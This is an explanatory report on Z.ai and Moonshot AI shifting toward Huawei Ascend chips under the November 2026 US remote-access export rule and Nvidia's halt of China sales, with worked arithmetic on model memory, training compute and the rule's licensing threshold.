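# Z.ai and Moonshot AI's shift to Huawei Ascend chips under US curbs, November 2026

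## What was reported, and why does changing chips matter to an AI lab?

Z.ai and Moonshot AI are Beijing companies that build large language models, AI systems that read and write text. Their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In November 2026 news outlets reported that both companies were speeding up their shift to Chinese processors, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, because the United States was closing off access to chips from the American company Nvidia, which Chinese labs have long preferred. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting sales to China. Two days later a US rule took effect that requires licences to let Chinese companies use advanced US chips located abroad.

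The available reports only weakly support the claim that both labs are shifting to Huawei chips. The part about Moonshot comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, which cited unnamed people. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of that report, says Moonshot had stepped up its efforts to rent computing in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chip makers. It does not name the chip makers or mention an order for Ascend chips. Z.ai has gone further. The same summary says it has partly switched on its own data centre, using Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, but does not name their maker. An October article, China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026), does name Huawei. It says Z.ai, under its other name Zhipu, and the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek were "reportedly" developing data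 centres with large numbers of Huawei chips, but it is weak evidence because it gives no source for this.

Huawei appears mostly in coverage of the industry as a whole. The New York Times published *Trump Tried to Cripple Huawei. Now It Is Central to China's A.I. Push* on 26 November. At about the same time, the technology news site The Information published *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips and Tokens*. Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, read the two articles together in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* and concluded that Huawei was central to what Chinese labs had left, alongside Alibaba's T-Head chips and other domestic suppliers. The Wall Street Journal's *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (2026) had covered the firms' dependence on Nvidia a few days before. Parekh's conclusion is a fair inference about the sector,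 but it is not evidence that Moonshot has moved anything to Ascend.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Kind of sourcing | Wording on the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | The Wall Street Journal | Newspaper report | Nvidia in the headline; neither "Ascend" nor "Chinese chips" in headline or summary |
| 26 November | Reuters, as Constantin relays it | Unnamed people, one of them familiar with Moonshot | "Chinese chipmakers"; no maker named |
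| 26 November | The New York Times | Newspaper report | "Huawei" in the headline, not "Ascend" |
| Late November | The Information | Includes unnamed Chinese researchers, as Parekh relays it | Neither "Ascend" nor "Chinese chips" in headline or summary |

Huawei's Ascend chips had already been linked to Kimi, Moonshot's family of models, in July. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Ascend* (DIGITIMES, 2026) covered chip makers' announcements that the new model worked on their systems immediately. A vendor can achieve this using only the published model files, so such support doesn't show that Moonshot served its own customers from Ascend chips. Moonshot was still looking for Nvidia chips as late as 6 November. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described its search for remote access to chips held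 in Europe by neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing. Any shift Moonshot is making therefore did not start from a preference for Huawei.

### The two labs

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot (Gordon, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, 2026). The company's models have grown quickly. Model size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a Chinese account of the search for computing power. The Information called K3 the largest open-source model in the world. Moonshot sells subscriptions and charges developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $15 from K3 and $50 from Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot has also been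 working with several American cloud companies on arrangements to share revenue when they host K3 on their own chips.

That last arrangement is partly a way of coping with shortage. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's release, because two days of requests had nearly reached the limit of its clusters' capacity. While developing the model, it had combined capacity from several cloud providers, according to reporting relayed by Semafor. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips was through data centres outside China.

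Z.ai makes the GLM models, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. The share price has had little to do with sales so far. Gordon puts 2025 revenue at $106 million and the market value, at its peaks this summer, at more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion), about 1,200 times revenue. The shares then lost 40% in two days after K3 came out. Developers paid $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, the June model that had made Z.ai known for coding. The company is also courting governments that want to run a model on domestic hardware and control their own data and updates. These customers probably give it a commercial reason, in addition to the US curbs, to make its models work on chips other than Nvidia's. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, is to have about 3 trillion parameters and is running late.

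Both labs give away their models. Anyone with enough hardware can download K3 and sell access to it, so a lab that wants to earn money from its own model has to serve it at a price that rivals with better chips cannot easily undercut. The choice of chip therefore affects the labs' income as well as the quality of their next models.

### What the chips have to do

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's chips are called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs, for neural processing units.

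Labs use AI chips for two different jobs. The first is training, which sets the model's parameters. In pretraining, the large first stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and its parameters are adjusted slightly after every batch of predictions. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Thousands or tens of thousands of chips work on one such run for months, and Huxiu notes that losing a single card can interrupt it, so engineers regularly save the full state of the run and can resume from the last good point. In post-training, which is usually smaller, the lab tunes the model on chosen examples, or has it write many answers and rewards the better ones.

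The second job is inference, or serving, which means running the finished model to answer users. Inference needs the parameters but none of the training data, so a lab can do the two jobs in different countries. According to Huxiu, four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 60 hard disks in their suitcases, holding 80 terabytes of data for a training run on rented Nvidia servers. They planned to bring home a few hundred gigabytes of parameters. Labs soon replaced such trips with remote logins, but they still did their pretraining on the best clusters abroad and their everyday inference on whatever computing they could get in China.

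The new rule affects the overseas part of that arrangement. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*). Tencent and Alibaba own data centres in China. Benjamin Ho, an equities strategist at Maybank also interviewed for the article, thinks start-ups such as Moonshot are the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their own competitors.

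Inference has two stages with different hardware limits. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, and the limit is how much arithmetic it can do per second. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again but does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed is mostly what limits decode.

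Decode also needs a record of the conversation so far. To choose the next token, the model compares its current position with every earlier token, using two lists of numbers per token in each layer, the "keys" and "values". Recomputing them at every step would be very wasteful, so the system stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. In a hypothetical but plausible model with 60 layers, each storing 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, the cache takes up about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens (a long document, or an afternoon of coding) would then fill about 25 gigabytes for one user. Designers have found ways to shrink the cache, but it still accounts for a large part of the cost of serving.

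### Why one chip is not enough

The processor needs fast access to both the parameters and the cache. Ordinary computer memory is too slow, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. HBM is expensive and limited in size. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a unit of computing power, has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read from it at a little over 3 terabytes per second.

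Now take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of K3, and store each parameter in 4 bits, which is half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The model takes up 1.4 terabytes, equal to the memory of 17.5 H100s. Two standard eight-chip servers could not hold it, even before storing any user's cache. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed, but no single chip comes close to 1.4 terabytes. The model must be split across many chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token they produce, so slow links between them keep the processors waiting for data.

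At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes 1.4 terabytes, compared with 2.8 at 8 bits and 5.6 at 16 bits, the format labs long used. 4-bit numbers are less precise because each can take only 16 different values, so engineers let small groups of parameters share a scaling factor, which restores some of the range and adds a little to the size. (If 32 parameters share one 8-bit factor, the 1.4 terabytes become about 1.5.) Using fewer bits also speeds up answers, because the chip has less data to fetch during decode. But a chip gets the full benefit only if its circuits can calculate in the format directly. Otherwise it has to expand the numbers before multiplying them, so the format saves memory but not arithmetic. A model's number format can therefore suit one make of chip better than another. In August 2025, DeepSeek said that the 8-bit format of its V3.1 model was meant for the coming generation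 of Chinese chips.

Most very large models, including K3, also use a design called mixture of experts. Much of the model is split into many separate blocks, the experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. If, for illustration, 50 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters work on any one token, then writing a token at 4 bits means reading 25 gigabytes, instead of the 1.4 terabytes needed if every parameter were used. At the H100's memory speed, reading 25 gigabytes takes about 8 thousandths of a second, and reading 1.4 terabytes takes almost half a second. Real systems are faster in both cases because many chips read at once, but the ratio stays the same. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model, because the next token may need different experts and so all of them must stay in memory. It also increases traffic between chips, because the experts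 sit on different ones.

Training takes far more memory because, besides the parameters, the chips have to hold the corrections they are computing and running averages of earlier corrections, often in higher precision. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs about 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s. That is only enough to store the model and these extra values. To finish training within months, a lab needs many times that number of chips, all of the same generation and on one fast network.

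A count of chips is a poor guide to what a lab can train. During 2023 and 2024, Chinese local governments and companies announced more than 500 computing centres, and at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Yet Huxiu describes labs that had money but could not find chips while machine rooms elsewhere in the country sat idle. The idle rooms mostly held older or scattered cards that nobody could join into one large cluster.

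### The software that binds labs to Nvidia

Even a lab with enough Ascend chips on a fast enough network could not simply move its programs to them. AI engineers mostly write in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which break a model down into operations such as multiplying tables of numbers, applying attention, or sending a token to a particular expert. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a small program written for one kind of chip. On Nvidia's chips, kernels run through CUDA, a software layer the company has been extending for almost two decades. Leading labs also write their own kernels for Nvidia chips where the standard ones are slow, and those kernels will not run on other chips.

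Huawei's counterpart is CANN, the toolkit for writing programs for Ascend. Verdict reported that Huawei has been opening CANN's source code to outside developers, and also covered its collaboration with Z.ai. Access to the code lets a lab's engineers fix or replace the parts that don't suit their model, though they still have to do that work themselves.

It is hard to say how much work the switch takes. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, compares it to rebuilding part of a factory, because labs have fitted their models, training tools and internal routines to CUDA. One researcher quoted there estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't separate training from inference, which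 should differ a good deal. To serve a model, a lab needs kernels that run it forwards, from prompt to answer. To train one, it also needs kernels for the reverse calculation, which works out how each parameter should change, and it has to keep thousands of chips in step for months. A small numerical fault in that time can spoil weeks of work before anyone notices.

Labs are therefore likely to move inference first and pretraining last. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that by June 2026 a growing number of labs were already experimenting with domestic chips for the earlier, harder phases of training.

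## What did the United States restrict in November 2026?

Until November 2026, US law was usually read to let Chinese companies rent any number of Nvidia's best chips, as long as the chips stayed outside China. Export controls covered goods, software and technology that crossed a border, and renting a remote computer moves none of these across one. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations. The bureau confirmed this advice in 2014.

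The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it released on 16 November that took effect when published three days later. This remote-access rule is an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once while the public can still comment. Comments close on 19 January 2027, and the bureau may then revise the rule.

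### Who needs a licence

The rule requires a licence for some movements of chips, but not for logging in to use them remotely. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a country needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargoed countries include China (including Hong Kong), Russia and Iran.

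In US export law, "knows" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier gains nothing by not asking. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This part of the rule depends on where a data centre's customer has its headquarters, not where the data centre is, so a Beijing lab cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Some early coverage, such as *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), wrongly described it as covering data centres in arms-embargoed nations.

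Many of the chips are already installed abroad and don't need to be shipped, and two provisions cover these. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts supplying Chinese customers in volume, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence then. A data centre that was already supplying Chinese customers before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to one content to run its present chips until they wear out.

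The United States can make such demands of a Malaysian or Finnish company because it claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that a US chip remains under US jurisdiction even when it is built into a foreign-made server. Many US export rules exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but this one does not.

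### How much computing is "significant"

The bureau set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

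The H200 has the same processor with more memory, so its limit is also about 760 chips. The newer B300 is fastest on 4-bit numbers, at roughly 15,000 trillion operations per second, which gives it about 60,000 TPP per chip and a limit of around 200 chips.

Suppose a European company owns a data centre in Finland with 4,000 H200s, and a Beijing lab signs a contract to rent 1,000 of them, or 15.8 million TPP. A supplier who ships the chips knowing of that contract needs a licence. If the lab rents only 500, or 7.9 million TPP, and none elsewhere, nobody needs one. But suppose it rents another 500 at a second site, and the operator has networked the two sites to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The bureau then treats them as linked data centres and counts the chips together, for a total of 15.8 million TPP.

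The wording is less clear on whether two unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 chips each in the same building would be counted together. The rule's background text refers to computing supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's description says "companies". The firm lists the threshold and how to count toward it as key issues for comment, and suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

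A block just below the threshold is still useful. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 fills the memory of 17.5 H100s, so 760 of them could hold about 43 copies of the model, before allowing for users' caches. Even some pretraining would fit. Kimi K2 used about 32 billion of its parameters on each token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

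6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Running at 40% of their top speed, a good result for a model of this design, 760 H100s would finish training in a little under four months, so a lab could in principle have trained its 2025 flagship within the limit. K3 has almost three times as many parameters, and storing its training state alone takes about 560 H100s. A lab also needs chips for experiments and failed runs. The threshold therefore most restricts the pretraining of the newest and largest models.

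This may explain why the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that Chinese labs may move their training to China and run inference abroad, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Until now they have mostly trained abroad and run inference in China. If the forecast is right, the labs will have to train on Chinese chips or on the Nvidia chips already in China.

### What stays allowed, and the five countries

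Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or social network shows each user, need no licence under the remote-access provision because, according to the bureau, they do not pose the same threat to national security. Data centres can still rent to customers from most other countries regardless of the threshold, and to Chinese customers below it. A licence is still possible above the threshold, because the bureau will review applications case by case rather than presume it will refuse them.

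American cloud companies can probably also keep running Chinese open-weight models for their own customers, since the computing goes to those customers. But the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so a revenue-sharing deal of the kind Moonshot has been negotiating might raise the question of whether the computing is also for Moonshot.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centres in Malaysia without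 waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The exemption appears to cover only this country-based requirement, so the American company would still need a licence to rent a large block of chips to a Chinese lab.

Two other changes matter less here. The bureau made it harder for chip designers in restricted destinations to have foreign factories make their advanced chips without a licence. It also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

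### Direct sales

Renting abroad had become so important because buying had been difficult for four years. Both governments had a hand in that.

| Date | Who acted | Effect on Nvidia's sales in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Bars the A100 and H100 without a licence |
| October 2023 | United States | Extends the controls to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits |
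| April 2025 | United States | Requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the 2023 limits |
| August 2025 | United States | Starts to license the H20 |
| September 2025 | China | Tells large technology companies to stop buying another chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D |
| January 2026 | United States | Opens the way to licences for the H200 |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia | Announces that it no longer ships licensed chips to China |

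The Bureau of Industry and Security took the first two steps in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and its 2023 revision of the same title. The A800 and H800 calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced but transferred data between chips more slowly. In 2023 the bureau stopped using that transfer speed as a test and used processing power instead, which brought both chips under the controls.

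President Trump reversed direction after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025 and said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would deny a licence, but now it would judge each application on its merits, subject to conditions such as testing in the United States and enough supply for American buyers. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

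Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, that would be some 80,000 chips.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. So Nvidia closed this route itself. The US government had approved the sales, and the previous day's remote-access rule dealt with a different problem.

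Company politics are one plausible motive for the halt. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 licences, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Technopolis News attributes his departure partly to an affair with the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. On the day of the halt, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security policy and export controls. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Huang has since returned. Kok and colleagues judge that China's chip shortage is far from over.

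### Beijing's pressure on buyers

Chinese regulators had also been acting against Nvidia. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company over claims that its H20 chip posed security risks, which Nvidia denied. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. In November 2025 Reuters reported that state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese chips, and that those in the early stages of construction would have to remove foreign ones.

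Beijing did not apply this pressure evenly. In January 2026, according to Reuters, customs officers were first told that H200s were not permitted, and within weeks the government approved a first batch for a few large companies. Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter shows that many more got through later. The most likely explanation is that Beijing was rationing imports because it wanted its own chip makers to have customers but did not want its best labs to fall behind while those chip makers improved.

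Labs that rented chips in Malaysia imported nothing, so this pressure hardly affected them. Until November, pressure from Washington hardly affected them either. This helps explain why young companies without their own data centres, including Moonshot, came to depend on chips rented abroad.

### Smuggling

US law has prohibited bringing restricted chips into China without a licence since 2022, so the change in this route has been in enforcement. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The new licences for five countries are also meant to help enforcement, by letting officials examine a buyer before the chips leave.

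Smuggling and remote access also overlap, since a middleman with a data centre in Southeast Asia can do either. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the rule closes off both kinds of indirect access, as quoted in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

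SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1 million chips, many times what Nvidia sold openly in its last full quarter. The estimate comes secondhand from one firm, and the conversion to chips is rough. Despite the rule, sellers on Shenzhen's grey market were still offering servers with B300s in late November. Nvidia has never had permission to sell B300s in China. One vendor said his customers included Russians and Iranians.

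### The reasons given and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated reason for the rule is military. It argues that with enough computing power, a Chinese company can train and run models that help to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also argues that restricting chip shipments achieves little if the same customer can use the chips remotely. The release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

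The government had planned the rule for months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the plan in August, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported just before the release that it was nearly finished. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal may have brought the date forward, but the rule did not originate with it.

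Nvidia has long objected to chip controls on market grounds, and Huang argued in April that the American technology industry would do the United States a disservice by giving up the Chinese market. The worry is that Chinese developers cut off from Nvidia will write their software for another company's chips. Supporters of the controls answer that the computing power itself matters more than the market. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as protection for America's lead in AI.

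Nvidia responded mildly to this rule. Kress said the company was still studying it and expected strong results anyway, because demand far exceeded supply. If so, Nvidia loses little revenue in the short run, and its concern about software remains its stronger argument.

Data-centre operators have more to lose. Many signed long contracts when the bureau's own published advice treated remote access as outside its rules. Morrison Foerster considers several of the bureau's statements about the legality of those earlier deals contestable. The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of old ones because sending chips to a company with a Chinese parent already required a licence anywhere in the world. That is true of chips the Chinese company takes possession of, but the 2009 advice had left renting unrestricted. Operators therefore have a fair complaint about the past, which the 90 days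 only partly address, even if the policy is sound from now on.

The host countries can object that the rule punishes them for what some traders did. In July 2025, Malaysia tried to address American concerns by requiring permits to re-export US AI chips. Its local operators now need licences, while their American competitors are exempt. Governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower status under US export law. The bureau cites the risk that chips will be diverted, and SemiAnalysis's estimate supports this if it is roughly right.

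The Chinese government has objected to US chip controls since 2022, arguing that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. The United States answers this objection by listing military uses in the rule. China's position is awkward because its own regulators have also cited security to keep Nvidia's chips out.

### What had changed by early December

The market changed before any deadline arrived. According to Stan, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres renting to Chinese companies. Operators in Asia looked for American tenants for their spare capacity, and rental prices dipped. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, presumably the four on the new list. By 4 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and reported that banks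 had paused related loans.

AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that research mentions no licences granted or new exemptions. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can still arrive until 21 December. Existing data centres can serve their Chinese customers until 17 February. On 5 December, a lab with a running contract therefore still had more than ten weeks of lawful access, if the data centre operator was willing to continue.

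## Which of Z.ai's work runs on Chinese chips, and are they Huawei's?

Z.ai serves many of its users from Chinese chips, and it has used Huawei's Ascend chips to train an image model and, with partners, a code model. The company has not said which chips it uses to train its main language models, or who makes the 100,000 or more Chinese chips it now uses for serving.

| Date | Work | Training or inference | Number of Chinese chips | Maker named |
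|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CodeGeeX, with Tsinghua University and Huawei | Training | 1,536 | Huawei |
| August 2025 | GLM models adapted to Ascend | Inference, with some fine-tuning planned | Not given | Huawei |
| January 2026 | GLM-Image | Training | Not given | Huawei |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 adapted to Chinese chips | Inference | Not given | Huawei and six others |
| July 2026 | 1-gigawatt data centre, partly running | Both intended | Several clusters of over 10,000, perhaps not all at this site | None |
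| August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Inference | Over 100,000 in Z.ai's serving as a whole | None |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Not stated | Not given | None |

### Why Z.ai started early

Z.ai lost direct access to American chips before most of its rivals did. The US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in January 2025, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026). The department said Z.ai's research helped modernise China's military, which the company disputed. Suppliers now need a licence to send Z.ai anything that falls under US export law, and the department presumes that it will refuse. Because this rule covers ordinary goods as well as the most advanced ones, Z.ai could not buy the H20 chip even while other Chinese companies still could. It was also unlikely to get the licences that Washington later granted for the H20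 and H200.

After the listing, Z.ai had no dependable way to buy Nvidia chips. It could still train on rented ones, because US officials then treated remote access as outside the export rules.

Z.ai's customers gave it another reason to consider Chinese chips. In the first half of 2025, 85% of the company's revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Many of these customers were large companies and public institutions, and Z.ai says they ask for adaptation to domestic computing, among other things.

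In August 2025 Z.ai announced that its GLM models worked with Huawei's Ascend processors and with the Kirin chips in Huawei's phones and laptops. This compatibility does not show that Z.ai had moved its own users onto Ascend. Verdict also reported a plan to fine-tune GLM models on Huawei's Ascend cloud service using CANN. Fine-tuning is a small form of post-training, and Z.ai had already done a larger job on Ascend in 2022, before the US listing, when it worked with Tsinghua University and Huawei on CodeGeeX, a model that writes computer code. According to the 2023 paper *CodeGeeX*, the team pretrained the model on a cluster of 1,536 Ascend 910 chips.

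### GLM-Image

In January 2026, Z.ai released another model trained on Huawei chips, GLM-Image, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Z.ai said it had trained the model from start to finish on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, using Huawei's MindSpore framework instead of PyTorch. Each server holds eight Ascend 910B chips, the generation before the 910C, with 64 gigabytes of memory per chip. Z.ai did not say how many servers it used.

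The model has two parts. The first, with 9 billion parameters, reads the description and generates a sequence of tokens that stand for pieces of an image, much as a language model generates words. The second, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, turns this rough plan into a detailed picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

Z.ai built the first part from GLM-4-9B, a text model it had released in April 2025, by training it to predict image tokens instead of words. The training began with images of 256 pixels a side, moved on to 512 pixels, and ended with a mixture of sizes up to 1,024. In post-training, Z.ai used reinforcement learning on each part separately, rewarding the first for composition and for following the description, and the second for fine detail and legible lettering. Z.ai has not said which chips it trained GLM-4-9B on, so the claim about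 Ascend covers all of the image training but not necessarily the earlier language training.

This was real training on Ascend, with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it is more than Z.ai has documented for any of its flagship language models. It was also a much smaller job. By the rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of both parts takes up

16 billion × 16 bytes = 256 gigabytes

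which fits in one Atlas server with half its memory to spare. Z.ai must have used many servers to finish in a reasonable time, but it could give each one a complete copy of the model and its own share of the images. GLM-5, the flagship Z.ai released a month later, has 744 billion parameters. Its training state takes up almost 12 terabytes, so it needs at least 24 such servers just to hold one copy, and a model of 3 trillion parameters, the size planned for GLM-5.5, needs 94. The servers must then exchange data at every step.

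The amount of arithmetic differs even more. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters on each token, and Z.ai pretrained it on 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Z.ai has not published a comparable figure for GLM-Image. If the larger part learned from a trillion tokens, the result would be

6 × 9 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 5.4 × 10²² operations

or less than a hundredth as much. GLM-Image also has no mixture of experts, so its training did not test how well Ascend servers cope with sending each token to experts on different chips. In early 2026 a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that Ascend had proved itself on smaller models like GLM-Image, but that its usefulness for training the flagship series was still undetermined.

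Some coverage claimed more than Z.ai had. eWeek called GLM-Image China's first AI model trained fully on domestic hardware, although Huawei had already trained its Pangu models on Ascend chips, and Z.ai had helped train CodeGeeX on them. The same article listed coding and reasoning scores for GLM-4.7, a language model from December 2025. Z.ai had not claimed that GLM-4.7 was trained on Ascend, though a reader of the article could easily assume it was.

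### The flagship language models

Z.ai confirmed in February that people could deploy GLM-5 on chips from seven Chinese makers: Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX, Enflame and Hygon. Some outside reports turned this into a claim that Z.ai had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Digital Applied, a website that checked the claim when GLM-5 came out, found that Z.ai had not confirmed what hardware it trained on. The lack of confirmation counts against the claim, because Z.ai had advertised training its image model, GLM-Image, on Ascend only a month before and would have had good reason to do the same for its flagship.

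In June, Jinju Hong of DigitalToday, a Korean news site, made a similar claim about GLM-5.2, reporting that Z.ai had trained it without Nvidia chips. The report drew on the cryptocurrency outlet Decrypt, and no known Z.ai document supports it. Z.ai's interim results make the claim doubtful. They describe at length how the company trained GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, but their section headed "Domestic Chips Power Domestic Models" covers only inference. If Z.ai had trained a leading model without Nvidia chips, it would probably have told investors there.

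### The 1-gigawatt data centre

In July Bloomberg reported that Z.ai had finished building a 1-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips. The fullest account, Phoenix Technology's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), is a Chinese summary that cites people familiar with the matter. It says Z.ai had begun to operate part of the site, which was to help it develop the GLM models. Chang (2026), in the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, cites separate unnamed sources who said Z.ai would use the site both to train and to deploy GLM. Neither account names a chip maker or reports that any training had started.

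According to Bloomberg's source, Z.ai had also built or was operating several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) counts these as domestic capacity too, and the headline of James's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026) describes them as running without any Nvidia chips. The Chinese summary describes only the data centre as wholly Chinese, and does not specify where the clusters are or whose chips they contain.

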